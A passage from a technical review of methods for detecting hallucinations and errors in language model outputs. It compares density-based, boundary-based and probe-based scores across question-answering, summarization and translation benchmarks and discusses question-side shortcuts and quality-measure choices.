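On TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, the combination scored below sequence probability, so anyone without new labels for these questions would have done better to leave the distance out. On SciQ it improved slightly, and on MMLU it kept most of its advantage, even though none of the other datasets uses multiple choice. SAPLMA lost more, dropping from 0.490 to 0.129 on MedQUAD and from 0.388 to 0.091 on SciQ.

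This test comes closer to the original idea of a density score, because the new answers come from a dataset that the reference set doesn't represent. If distance from known material reliably indicated error, it should have been most useful here. But every answer came from the unfamiliar dataset, so the test still measured how well the score ranked answers that were all novel in that sense.

Research on images offers a possible explanation for the losses. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested how well MD separates familiar images from foreign ones. Restricting it to the directions that best distinguished one foreign collection raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but those directions made MD worse at detecting other collections. Finding the right directions required examples of the foreign images MD was supposed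 to detect. The regression in the language experiments may likewise need graded answers to identify which differences matter, and those differences may change from medical questions to popular misconceptions.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried a way of combining the scores that worked better. It ranks answers close to the correct ones by sequence probability alone and combines that probability with the distance only for the rest. On left-out datasets it reached 0.283 on TruthfulQA, 0.355 on MedQUAD, 0.644 on SciQ and 0.770 on MMLU. The TruthfulQA and MedQUAD figures are almost identical to those of sequence probability, so the distance probably contributed little on those two datasets.

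### Closeness to output tokens and decision boundaries

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (ICML 2026), Liu, Pourreza and colleagues adapt two methods for detecting unfamiliar images to detect hallucinations, without using graded answers. They treat the choice of each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible class. They argue that a language model inventing an answer resembles an image classifier that must choose one of its known labels for a kind of object it has never seen.

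At each step, the model's last layer compares the current embedding z with a weight vector w for every token, and gives the token a raw score of w·z + b, where b is a constant. The token with the highest raw score is the model's first choice. The first of the two hallucination scores measures how closely the embedding points in the direction of that token's weight vector:

closeness = w·(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖.

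Here μ is the centre of the training embeddings and ‖ ‖ denotes length. A low value counts as a warning.

The second score measures how far the embedding would have to move before another token overtook the first choice. For an alternative token c, the distance to that boundary is

(raw score of first choice − raw score of c) / ‖w_first − w_c‖.

The method averages this distance over the strongest alternatives and divides by ‖z − μ‖. Suppose the first choice has a raw score of 12 and an alternative has 9, the difference between their weight vectors has length 1.5, and the embedding is 20 from the centre μ. The boundary is (12 − 9)/1.5 = 2 away, and dividing by 20 gives 0.1. If the alternative's raw score were 11.7, the result would be 0.01, because the model would be close to choosing a different token. Both methods average their scores over all the tokens of an answer.

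The centre μ is the only part of either formula that refers to familiar data. It is impractical to compute over a large model's training text, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the point at which the last layer comes closest to giving all tokens the same raw score. Llama 3.2 3B has no constants b, so this point is the origin. In their test on 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, the closeness score detected wrong answers better when measured from the origin than from the centre of familiar data, here the average embedding of the dataset's training questions. Its AUROC was 0.661 from the origin and 0.628 from the average embedding, compared with 0.632 for perplexity.

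With the boundary score, the AUROC rose to 0.692 when the method considered the 1,000 strongest alternatives, a number chosen using training data. Changing this number made little difference. The AUROC was 0.686 with only the strongest alternative and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. The next table compares the scores on CommonsenseQA and two sets of mathematical problems, first for Llama 3.2 3B and then for the larger Qwen 3 32B.

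| Score | CommonsenseQA | GSM8k | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 / 0.584 | 0.696 / 0.769 | 0.729 / 0.539 |
| Closeness to token weights | 0.661 / 0.645 | 0.763 / 0.758 | 0.744 / 0.603 |
| Distance to boundaries | 0.692 / 0.657 | 0.764 / 0.806 | 0.762 / 0.654 |

The boundary score outperformed perplexity in all six comparisons, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck. The case for the closeness score is weaker. On CommonsenseQA with Llama, the probability of the model's first choice at each step had an AUROC of 0.660, practically the same as closeness. This probability did worse than closeness on the mathematical problems, with 0.739 on GSM8k and 0.660 on AQuA. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage of their scores can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

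Both scores measure confidence, although they come from novelty detection. With the centre at the origin and no constants b, they depend only on the embedding's direction. Doubling the length of the embedding in the example would raise the raw scores to 24 and 18 and put the boundary 4 away, but dividing by the new length of 40 would again give 0.1. The MD from a reference set centred at the origin would quadruple. An embedding can therefore move far from all familiar inputs without changing either score.

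Li and colleagues also distinguish an image classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose from an input's distance from the training data. Neither is enough to determine whether the input came from a different source. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog. Liu and colleagues' results show that the geometry of the last layer contains information about errors, some of which perplexity doesn't capture, but they don't show that the questions answered wrongly were unfamiliar.

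### Distances to correct and incorrect answers

Xu and colleagues extended Vazhentsev and colleagues' approach by adding a second reference set made of the model's mistakes. They measured how far each generated token lies from the tokens of correct answers (d_corr) and from those of incorrect answers (d_inc). Each distance is the square root of an MD with its own centre and covariance.

They compute these distances on numbers that describe how each token's embedding changes through the network, rather than on the raw embeddings. One group of numbers measures how much each layer's feed-forward block, the part thought to store most factual knowledge, contributes to the embedding. Another measures the angle by which the embedding turns from one stage to the next. The last two groups measure the embedding's angles to the average embeddings for correctly and incorrectly answered questions. For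 Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 252 numbers per token.

If a model has stored a fact, its feed-forward blocks should contribute strongly and turn the embedding toward the answer. Xu and colleagues found, on average, stronger contributions combined with larger turns when the model answered correctly.

Subtracting d_inc² from d_corr² would give an RMD, with correct answers as the reference set and incorrect ones as the background. Xu and colleagues instead use the two distances and the token's probability as separate inputs to a model trained to predict correctness. In principle, that model could also learn to predict a higher risk of error when both distances are large, a pattern that subtraction would hide.

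For Gemma 3 4B, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.79 across the six datasets, against 0.66 for perplexity. It did best on TruthfulQA, with 0.86 against 0.60, and gained almost nothing on CommonsenseQA, with 0.72 against 0.71. To check whether the extra training explained the gain, Xu and colleagues applied the same training to most of the simpler scores, which mostly left their performance unchanged or made it worse. But each of those scores provided only a single number to learn from. A classifier trained on the embeddings and the same labels, like SAPLMA, would have been a stronger baseline, but Xu and colleagues didn't include one.

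The paper calls questions that the model answered correctly "in-distribution" and those it answered wrongly "out-of-distribution". This makes the link between unfamiliarity and error true by definition. The BBC experiment instead classified articles as familiar or unfamiliar by their source, then tested whether the unfamiliar ones had worse summaries. The paper's results support only the narrower claim that a model's internal processing differs between right and wrong answers.

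Xu and colleagues use their score to decide when a model should answer and when it should say that it doesn't know. The user chooses what share of questions the model should answer, and a set of graded calibration questions fixes the threshold that achieves it. The share of given answers that are right is then at least roughly

(share of right answers kept × overall accuracy) / share of questions answered.

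For example, say a model is right on 60 percent of questions, and a score selects half of the questions for it to answer. If that half includes 70 percent of the questions it gets right, then 84 percent of the answers it gives are correct (0.7 × 0.6 / 0.5). Averaged over datasets and thresholds, 75 percent of the answers given under this method were correct.

The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Xu and colleagues met this condition by splitting each dataset at random, using half as the reference set and a tenth as the test set. On questions from a different source, the threshold may let through more wrong answers than the guarantee allows.

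## Whether a score recognizes the kind of question or the truth of the answer

A score can predict errors without containing any information about individual answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions about geography and 100 about medieval poetry, and a model gets 10 percent of the geography questions and 60 percent of the poetry questions wrong. A predictor based only on topic gives every poetry question the same high score and every geography question the same low score.

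The model gives 70 wrong answers and 130 right ones, which form 9,100 pairs. In 5,400 of these (60 × 90), the wrong answer is about poetry and the right one about geography, so the predictor orders them correctly. In 400 (10 × 40), it orders them incorrectly. The other 3,300 pairs share a topic and a score, so each counts as half:

AUROC = (5,400 + 3,300/2) / 9,100 ≈ 0.77.

That is as good as many of the error detectors described so far, but within either topic the predictor is no better than guessing. The figure also depends on the mix of questions, much as the pooled correlation did for the BBC summarizer. With 180 geography questions and 20 poetry questions, it falls to 0.68.

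A density score benefits from this effect only if the harder topic also lies further from the reference set. If the reference set contains both topics in equal numbers, the distance does not indicate which one is harder. A predictor trained on graded answers can benefit however familiar both topics are, because it can learn from the grades which one is harder.

### How much the question alone predicts

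*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) compares two predictors of Llama 3 8B's errors to estimate the question's contribution. The first is a small neural network whose input is Llama's embedding just as it begins to answer. The second is the same kind of network, but its input is an embedding of the question from sBERT, a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. sBERT can represent a question's topic and form, but it can store few facts and receives no information about Llama. If the second network can still predict Llama's errors, the clues must be in the questions.

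Predictions from the question alone had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Seo and colleagues then made some of the datasets harder to predict this way by removing question types that are easy to guess or by testing on subjects absent from the training questions. In the table, ParaRel covers 31 kinds of fact, such as a person's field of work, and Explain asks for a description of a named subject. HotpotQA questions usually require combining several facts.

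| Dataset | Llama's embedding | Question alone |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| ParaRel, new kinds of fact | 0.703 | 0.576 |
| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.686 | 0.619 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or number questions | 0.757 | 0.641 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.732 | 0.554 |

On the original ParaRel, Llama's embedding improves on guessing by 0.388. The question alone improves on guessing by 0.326, which is 84 percent as much. On the original Explain, the question alone gives 56 percent of the embedding's improvement. The larger Llama 3 70B showed similar trends.

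Some of these clues have nothing to do with truth. ParaRel lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, so "mathematics" counts as wrong, although he worked in both. A predictor that learns to predict errors on all questions about fields of work is partly detecting gaps in the answer key. Accuracy also varies with the form of the question. On Mintaka, Llama got 73 percent of yes/no questions right, but only 40 percent of those that ask for a number. The wording of the answers can be another clue. On the HaluEval dataset, whose prompts contain both a correct and a false answer, *PARALLAX* reports an AUROC of 0.98 from that wording alone.

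Both predictors got worse on new kinds of fact in ParaRel, but the gap between them grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Llama's embedding therefore contains information that the question's embedding lacks. On Explain, however, the gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.07 when the subjects were new.

Subtracting one AUROC from the other gives only a rough estimate of what the model's embedding adds. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a high AUROC from the question alone leaves less room for improvement. sBERT may also represent how obscure a name is. In that case, the method attributes some of the familiarity that density scores are meant to measure to the question.

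Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made a similar comparison with six models and a larger text encoder from OpenAI. On TriviaQA, the encoder's embedding of the question predicted errors with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.85, and did better than the model's own embedding for five of the six models. When they tested the same TriviaQA-trained predictors on the birth years of notable people, the model's own embedding did better for all six. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.630 with the encoder's embedding, and from 0.804 to 0.722 with the model's own.

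These results help explain why density scores failed on TriviaQA. An ordinary embedding of a trivia question contains clear information about whether a model will get it wrong, but the predictors needed graded answers to use that information, and MD uses none. The comparison is indirect, because the density scores on TriviaQA used embeddings of the answers.

Even a model's own embedding may mostly reflect the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that embeddings taken before the model answers encode a question's difficulty for people more clearly than the model's own success rate on it. The model's success became harder to predict as it reasoned more.

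### Removing the question's direction from the answer

In May 2026, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove the question's influence from the answer's embedding. At each layer, they take the embedding q of the question's last token and the embedding a of the answer's last token. From a, they subtract the part that points along q:

a⊥ = a − (a·q / ‖q‖²) q.

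For example, if q = (1, 1) and a = (3, 1), then a·q = 4 and ‖q‖² = 2, so the method subtracts (4/2)q = (2, 2) from a. This leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to q. The method then selects the layers and individual numbers that best separate right answers from wrong ones, and trains a small neural network on them. One version uses only the remainder a⊥, and another also uses the question's embedding.

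They tested both versions on four models and four datasets, including BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The next table gives AUROCs on BioASQ. The first figure in each cell is for a predictor trained on other BioASQ questions, and the second is for a predictor trained on three general datasets. SAPLMA, the earlier classifier, uses the answer's embedding without removing anything from it.

| Model | SAPLMA | Remainder only | Remainder and question |
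|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.757 / 0.592 | 0.746 / 0.722 | 0.811 / 0.710 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.792 / 0.568 | 0.775 / 0.756 | 0.835 / 0.653 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.817 / 0.553 | 0.784 / 0.767 | 0.857 / 0.716 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.832 / 0.636 | 0.800 / 0.775 | 0.860 / 0.743 |

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the version with the question's embedding was the best method in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. On transfer to BioASQ, the remainder alone was better for all four models. Information from the question therefore helps most when new questions resemble the ones with graded answers.

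Some signs of a hard question still apparently carry over from general knowledge to biomedicine. In a further test on the two Qwen models, a predictor that used only the question's embedding reached 0.71 and 0.73 on BioASQ after training on the general datasets. One that used only the answer's embedding reached 0.66 and 0.72.

The same test suggests that the subtraction explains only part of the improvement over SAPLMA. For Qwen3 14B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.553. Yao and colleagues' selection procedure reached 0.661 on the unaltered answer embedding and 0.767 with the subtraction. For the 30B model, subtracting a random direction gave 0.726, not far below the 0.775 from subtracting the question's direction.

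Subtracting one direction also does not remove all information about the topic. For Qwen3 14B, a measure of how closely the embeddings track whether a question came from BioASQ fell from 0.207 to 0.114.

### Two answers to the same question

A more reliable way to exclude the question is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) ran this test on synthetic logic puzzles with a 2.6-billion-parameter model. A predictor used the model's embeddings from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Across questions, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on 1,164 further puzzles, confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the embeddings.

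When one answer to a question was correct and another was wrong, the predictor gave the correct one a higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 64 to 84 percent, but it is very unlikely to be 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. The embeddings therefore contained information about more than the puzzle's difficulty. Much of this information was also in the text, since a language model trained to read the same tokens did about as well. The test was inconclusive on GSM8K.

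Similar evidence exists for factual questions. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), using a trained predictor to choose among 30 answers to the same question raised accuracy on every task tested. The gain was 30 to 40 points in some cases, on questions that the model usually answered wrongly or answered differently each time. *Inside-Out* (2025) trains its predictor on both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so the predictor can't separate them using the question alone.

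### What embeddings add to the model's output

Information about a particular answer is less useful if the model's output already provides it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong baseline without embeddings. It combined the answer's identity, form and text, the prompt, and signals such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers. They then added a prediction from the model's embeddings and measured how much the AUROC rose.

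Both of their tasks concern computer security. In the open-ended task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its identifier from a public catalogue. The other task is a multiple-choice exam.

| Task and model | Baseline | Embeddings alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Open-ended, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
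| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |
| Multiple choice, Llama, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 |

Li and colleagues emphasize gains over the baseline of about 0.004 on the open-ended task and 0.039 on multiple choice. The multiple-choice gain is for Llama, and it fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when they added Llama's full written response to the baseline. Embeddings predicted errors best on the open-ended task, but that is also where they improved on the baseline least.

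The open-ended result is weak evidence about factual errors in general. An answer counted as wrong only if its identifier didn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as right. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, possibly because the same invented identifiers appeared in both the training and test data. Embeddings could improve on the full baseline by at most 0.011. In a variant of the task that used separate blocks of identifiers for training and testing, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain from embeddings rose to 0.029.

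The multiple-choice result is more informative. For Qwen, the question and its options predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.58, so recognizing the kind of question explains little. The probabilities and agreement between answers reached 0.826 by themselves. The result also shows that a large gain from embeddings can reflect a weak baseline. When the researchers removed the probabilities and agreement from the baseline, its AUROC fell to 0.568 and the apparent gain from embeddings rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined predictor got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825.

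In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a similar overlap in synthetic logic problems. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The model always said yes, although half the conclusions were invalid. But the difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for its embeddings. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.980 and 0.989, so the embeddings added almost nothing.

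### When it is enough to know which questions are risky

A warning can be useful to a question-answering service whether it recognizes the kind of question or the truth of the answer. In the two-topic example, sending all 100 poetry questions to an expert would catch 60 of the 70 errors, while sending 100 random questions would catch 35 on average. The error rate among the unchecked answers would be 10 percent instead of 35. Because the predictor doesn't need the answer, the service could also look up the answer to a risky question or pass the question to a stronger model before the first model writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest such uses, including fallback systems and human review.

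This reply holds only if the service receives both easy and hard kinds of question. If every user asks about medieval poetry, the predictor flags everything, and the expert has to check 40 right answers for every 60 wrong ones.

The predictor also depends on each topic staying about as difficult as it was in the graded data. Suppose an update reduces the model's error rate on poetry to 5 percent and leaves geography at 10 percent. The old predictor still gives poetry the higher risk scores, so its AUROC falls to 0.41, worse than guessing. Predictors can also perform worse on new subjects, as those that relied on question information did when they were applied to BioASQ. A density score needs no graded training answers, but its user has to assume that unfamiliar topics are harder, which was false for the medical translations in the *Rainproof* experiment.

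Finally, the response to a warning must make sense for the question as a whole, as looking up every poetry question does. A topic score doesn't help a reader who has two answers about poetry and time to check only one, or a system that generates several answers to the same question and has to select the best.

The service can test whether its predictor does more than recognize risky topics by computing the AUROC within each topic as well as across all topics. If the AUROCs within topics are close to 0.5, a list of risky topics would work just as well and would be easier to correct after an update.

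## Why question answering and summarization give different results

Density scores looked useful when Ren and colleagues tested a BBC-trained summarizer on chats and Reddit stories, but they looked useless when Vashurin and colleagues used them to rank answers to trivia questions. The task clearly affects how well these scores work. Agnimo and colleagues ranked 46 scores by how well they detected hallucinations. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was only 0.09 to 0.13 across datasets for the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 across models for the same dataset.

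But the summarization and trivia experiments differed in at least five ways, and any of them could explain the gap:

- The summarizer found the information it needed in its prompt, while the trivia models had to recall it from their weights, the numbers fixed by training.
- The summarization test merged familiar and unfamiliar datasets, while the trivia test used a single dataset.
- People gave the summaries a general rating, while a trivia answer counted as good if it matched a known answer.
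- Summaries are longer than trivia answers.
- The rival confidence score was weaker for the summaries, which made density look better by comparison.

### Summaries without a distribution shift

The most informative further result is a test of density scores on summaries from a single familiar source. Vashurin and colleagues ran this test on 2,000 articles from XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Ren and colleagues had used to train their summarizer. As with trivia, they fitted and tested the density scores on the same dataset, so there was no shift to detect. They did the same with two sets of translations into English.

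The next table gives their PRRs, with Stable LM 2 12B first and Mistral 7B second. COMET is a model trained to score translations. The agreement score measures how much several outputs that the language model generates for the same input support one another, so it takes much more computation than the others.

| Test and quality measure | MD | RMD | Sequence probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
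| XSum, ROUGE-L | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.07 | −0.24 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.13 |
| XSum, AlignScore | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.05 | −0.09 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| French to English, COMET | 0.00 / −0.05 | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.22 |
| French to English, AlignScore | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
| German to English, COMET | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.34 |
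| German to English, AlignScore | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 0.31 / 0.29 |

On XSum, MD and RMD had PRRs between 0.00 and 0.11, so discarding the summaries with the highest density scores worked little better than discarding summaries at random. The BBC summarizer's results were similar. Output RMD had a tau of 0.053 within BBC articles and 0.385 once the unfamiliar datasets were added. The two experiments used different models, measures of quality and statistics, but in both, density scores were weak predictors of summary quality within BBC articles. Much of the early advantage in summarization therefore came from including unfamiliar datasets.

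Distribution shift should make density scores more informative in question answering too, since the T5 model answered none of the Russian questions correctly. Density is informative for both tasks when the inputs have shifted but close to useless otherwise, except on the arithmetic problems in GSM8k.

Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, describe a similar split in classification. They compared how well a classifier's confidence and its MD detect misclassified inputs and inputs from a different source. Each measure did well on only one of these tasks.

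### Longer outputs and mixed datasets

To test whether length matters, Vashurin and colleagues grouped both models' outputs on all seven datasets into bands by character count, with roughly the same number of outputs in each band. They measured quality with AlignScore.

| Characters in output | MD | RMD | Sequence probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
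| 3–6 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | −0.23 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability gets worse as outputs get longer, but the density scores don't get better. Length alone evidently doesn't make them work.

The table is hard to interpret beyond that because each band mixes datasets. The PRR reaches 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, but it never exceeded 0.34 by AlignScore or accuracy on XSum, GSM8k or either translation set separately. This is probably because the middle bands contain both summaries and translations, which are similar in length but get very different grades. The average AlignScore was below 0.1 for the XSum summaries and above 0.8 for the translations. If a band contained equal numbers of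 both, and every summary had an AlignScore of 0.05 and every translation 0.85, a score that only ranked all summaries as riskier than all translations would have a PRR of 1.

Merging datasets could have helped density scores in the same way, but it didn't. Vashurin and colleagues used a separate reference set for each dataset. They measured a summary's distance from other XSum summaries and a translation's distance from other translations, so neither kind was more novel by this standard. The BBC experiment used one reference set for all the datasets, so chats were far from it and BBC articles were near it. Merging datasets therefore favours a density score only if the datasets share a reference set and those further from it are also harder.

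Comparing XSum with translation is a cleaner test of length, because the reference summaries average 30 tokens and the reference translations 33. With quality measured by COMET, sequence probability had PRRs of 0.31 to 0.50 on translation, but on XSum its PRR never exceeded 0.06 by either quality measure, and length can't explain that difference. MD stayed near zero on both tasks, although it reached 0.29 and 0.38 on GSM8k, where solutions average 129 tokens. Density may work only when outputs are about that long and errors also make the text look unusual.

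### A source in the prompt

It seems plausible that density scores predict errors better when the input contains the facts, as in summarization. The model doesn't have to recall them, so gaps in its knowledge matter less, and errors might come mainly from texts it processes poorly.

The question-answering dataset CoQA tests this idea, because its prompts contain the passage that each question is about. As with TriviaQA, its answers average about four tokens, Vashurin and colleagues graded them by AlignScore, and the test involved no shift. MD's PRR was about −0.14 on TriviaQA and −0.03 on CoQA, so a source in the prompt was not enough to make MD useful. The PRR of the rival method, sequence probability, changed more and was only about half as high on CoQA as on TriviaQA. The passage may not be the only cause of these differences, because the questions also differ.

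Agnimo and colleagues found a similar drop across many kinds of score. All six families of scores, including the density scores, did better than chance on average on short questions answered from memory. Their averages were closer to chance on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents.

One reason is that a score computed from the prompt can't distinguish between faithful and unfaithful responses to the same document. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector that runs a second model on both the document and the response, then averages the embeddings of the response's tokens. It leaves out the document's tokens because faithful and unfaithful responses share the same document.

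A density score computed from the output avoids that problem, but it compares the summary with other summaries instead of with its own article.

*LatentAudit* (2026) keeps the Mahalanobis formula but measures from the document instead of the centre of a reference set:

D(a, d) = √[(a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)].

Here a is the embedding of the answer and d is an embedding of the retrieved document. A separate text encoder produces d, and a linear map fitted on a tenth of the data converts it to the model's own space. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the set of embeddings for the prompt's tokens with the set for the response's tokens, and treats a large distance between them as a sign of hallucination. The method uses training data to choose which parts of the model to take these embeddings from.

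Both methods address faithfulness more directly than a density score does, but neither measures novelty. An unfaithful summary of a familiar document should get a higher score than a faithful summary of a very strange one. The methods may also favour copying, since a summary that repeats the article's sentences is likely to stay closer to it than one that rewords the same facts.

### Changing the measure of quality

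The translation results show how much the choice of quality measure matters, because the translations and uncertainty scores are the same under each measure. For Stable LM's translations from German, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.50 by COMET and RMD had 0.08. By AlignScore, they had 0.11 and 0.10. RMD therefore looks far worse than sequence probability by COMET but about as good by AlignScore, although its own PRR barely changed.

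The agreement score performed clearly best when the methods were evaluated with AlignScore. This may be partly because it works much like AlignScore, using a different language model to judge whether the sampled outputs support one another.

The contrast is even greater for a method that compares the probability of uncertain tokens with and without the article in the prompt. On Stable LM's XSum summaries, its PRR was 0.61 with ROUGE-L, the best of any method, but only 0.04 with AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of summary quality. For Mistral, though, the method's PRRs with the two metrics were similar, at 0.32 and 0.28.

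Which method performs better can depend on how summary quality is measured. Vazhentsev and colleagues combined token distances with sequence probability and trained the combination on other datasets to predict AlignScore. On SAMSum's chat summaries, the combination did better than sequence probability alone when quality was measured by AlignScore (0.314 against 0.218), but worse when it was measured by ROUGE-L (0.207 against 0.452).

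Ren and colleagues relied mainly on human ratings because each dataset has its own style of summary. A reference summary in XSum is typically one sentence, while one in CNN/Daily Mail has several, so a summarizer trained on XSum would score lower on CNN articles just for writing a single sentence. Human ratings avoid this problem, but they combine faithfulness with fluency and relevance, whereas most trivia answers are either right or wrong. When density predicts the rating of a summary but not the truth of an answer, part of the reason may be that the rating also measures qualities other than accuracy.

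### How far XSum can be trusted

The results without a shift depend heavily on XSum, which is a poor test of factual error. Maynez and colleagues found that more than three quarters of its reference summaries contain something the article doesn't support. A completely faithful summary can therefore fully match fewer than a quarter of the references. A model that invents a plausible age or place name may even score slightly higher, because the invented detail will occasionally match the reference.

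Comparing a summary with a single reference is also generally harsh. The articles average 544 tokens and the references 30, so a good summary might choose different facts from the reference. AlignScore would penalize correct details missing from the reference if it checks whether the reference supports the summary, or reference details missing from the summary if it checks the reverse.

The average AlignScores were very low, at 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. This may be partly because the summaries were bad, since neither model had been tuned to follow instructions and the prompts contained no examples. But the average ROUGE-L scores were 0.21 for Stable LM and 0.23 for Mistral, so the summaries shared some wording with the references.

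Averages this low leave little for any score to predict. Since AlignScore can't be negative, at most 10 percent of Stable LM's summaries can have scored above 0.3, and at most 23 percent of Mistral's. For illustration, suppose every Stable LM summary scored either 0 or 1, so that 60 of the 2,000 were good. Discarding up to half of the summaries in perfect order would raise the average quality, taken over all the stages, from 0.030 to

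0.03 × 2 ln 2 ≈ 0.042.

RMD's PRR of 0.10 would then mean a rise from 0.030 to about 0.031. With only 60 good summaries, chance would typically move the PRR by about 0.16 in either direction. AlignScore is graded, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. Vashurin and colleagues report margins below 0.01, which are probably too small to account for the random choice of test articles. It is therefore unclear whether the PRRs of MD and RMD on XSum differ from zero.

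Some of the other XSum figures are odd. RDE, which compresses the embeddings, had a PRR of −0.59 for Stable LM by AlignScore, against 0.03 for MD on the same summaries. MD combined with perplexity scored −0.29 for Stable LM and −0.35 for Mistral, worse than either measure alone for both models. The few summaries with high AlignScores must have been unusual in some way that raised their uncertainty scores under these methods. Reading those summaries would be worthwhile before drawing conclusions from the figures.

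Researchers still use XSum. Following the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) tests its uncertainty score on all 11,334 XSum test articles to cover a task that requires longer responses than trivia questions do.

### A weak rival

The supervised token-distance score appears to do much better than sequence probability on XSum. For Llama 3.1 8B, its PRR was 0.389 by ROUGE-L and 0.181 by AlignScore, compared with −0.343 and −0.128 for sequence probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and tested the score on the same dataset, so a shift between training and test data doesn't explain this advantage.

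The next table compares that result with those for two other summarization datasets and PubMedQA, which has long answers to biomedical questions. Each cell lists Llama first and Gemma 2 9B second. "Distance alone" is the regression on RMD from good responses, without sequence probability. As before, the PRRs cover the full range from discarding no outputs to discarding all of them.

| Dataset and quality measure | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Distance alone |
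|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, ROUGE-L | −0.343 / −0.345 | −0.384 / −0.361 | 0.389 / 0.444 |
| XSum, AlignScore | −0.128 / −0.139 | −0.108 / −0.191 | 0.181 / 0.239 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 0.452 / 0.381 | 0.080 / 0.206 | 0.338 / 0.193 |
| SAMSum, AlignScore | 0.218 / 0.246 | 0.308 / 0.298 | 0.282 / 0.282 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-L | 0.021 / −0.025 | 0.150 / 0.078 | 0.138 / 0.034 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, AlignScore | 0.096 / 0.053 | 0.242 / 0.010 | −0.004 / 0.063 |
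| PubMedQA, ROUGE-L | −0.155 / −0.526 | 0.215 / 0.557 | 0.351 / 0.541 |
| PubMedQA, AlignScore | −0.011 / −0.214 | −0.044 / 0.200 | 0.213 / 0.299 |

For Llama, with summaries graded by ROUGE-L, distance had a similar PRR on XSum (0.389) and SAMSum (0.338). It beat sequence probability by 0.73 on XSum but trailed it by 0.11 on SAMSum, nearly all because sequence probability's own PRR differs by 0.8 between the two datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail, distance was close to useless for both models when summaries were graded by AlignScore. Summarization therefore doesn't favour distance in general, even when the distance score is trained on graded summaries.

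PubMedQA shows the same pattern as XSum, although it is a question-answering dataset. Sequence probability did worse than random discarding for both models, and distance did well. The gap between the two measures therefore depends more on the dataset than on whether the task is question answering or summarization.

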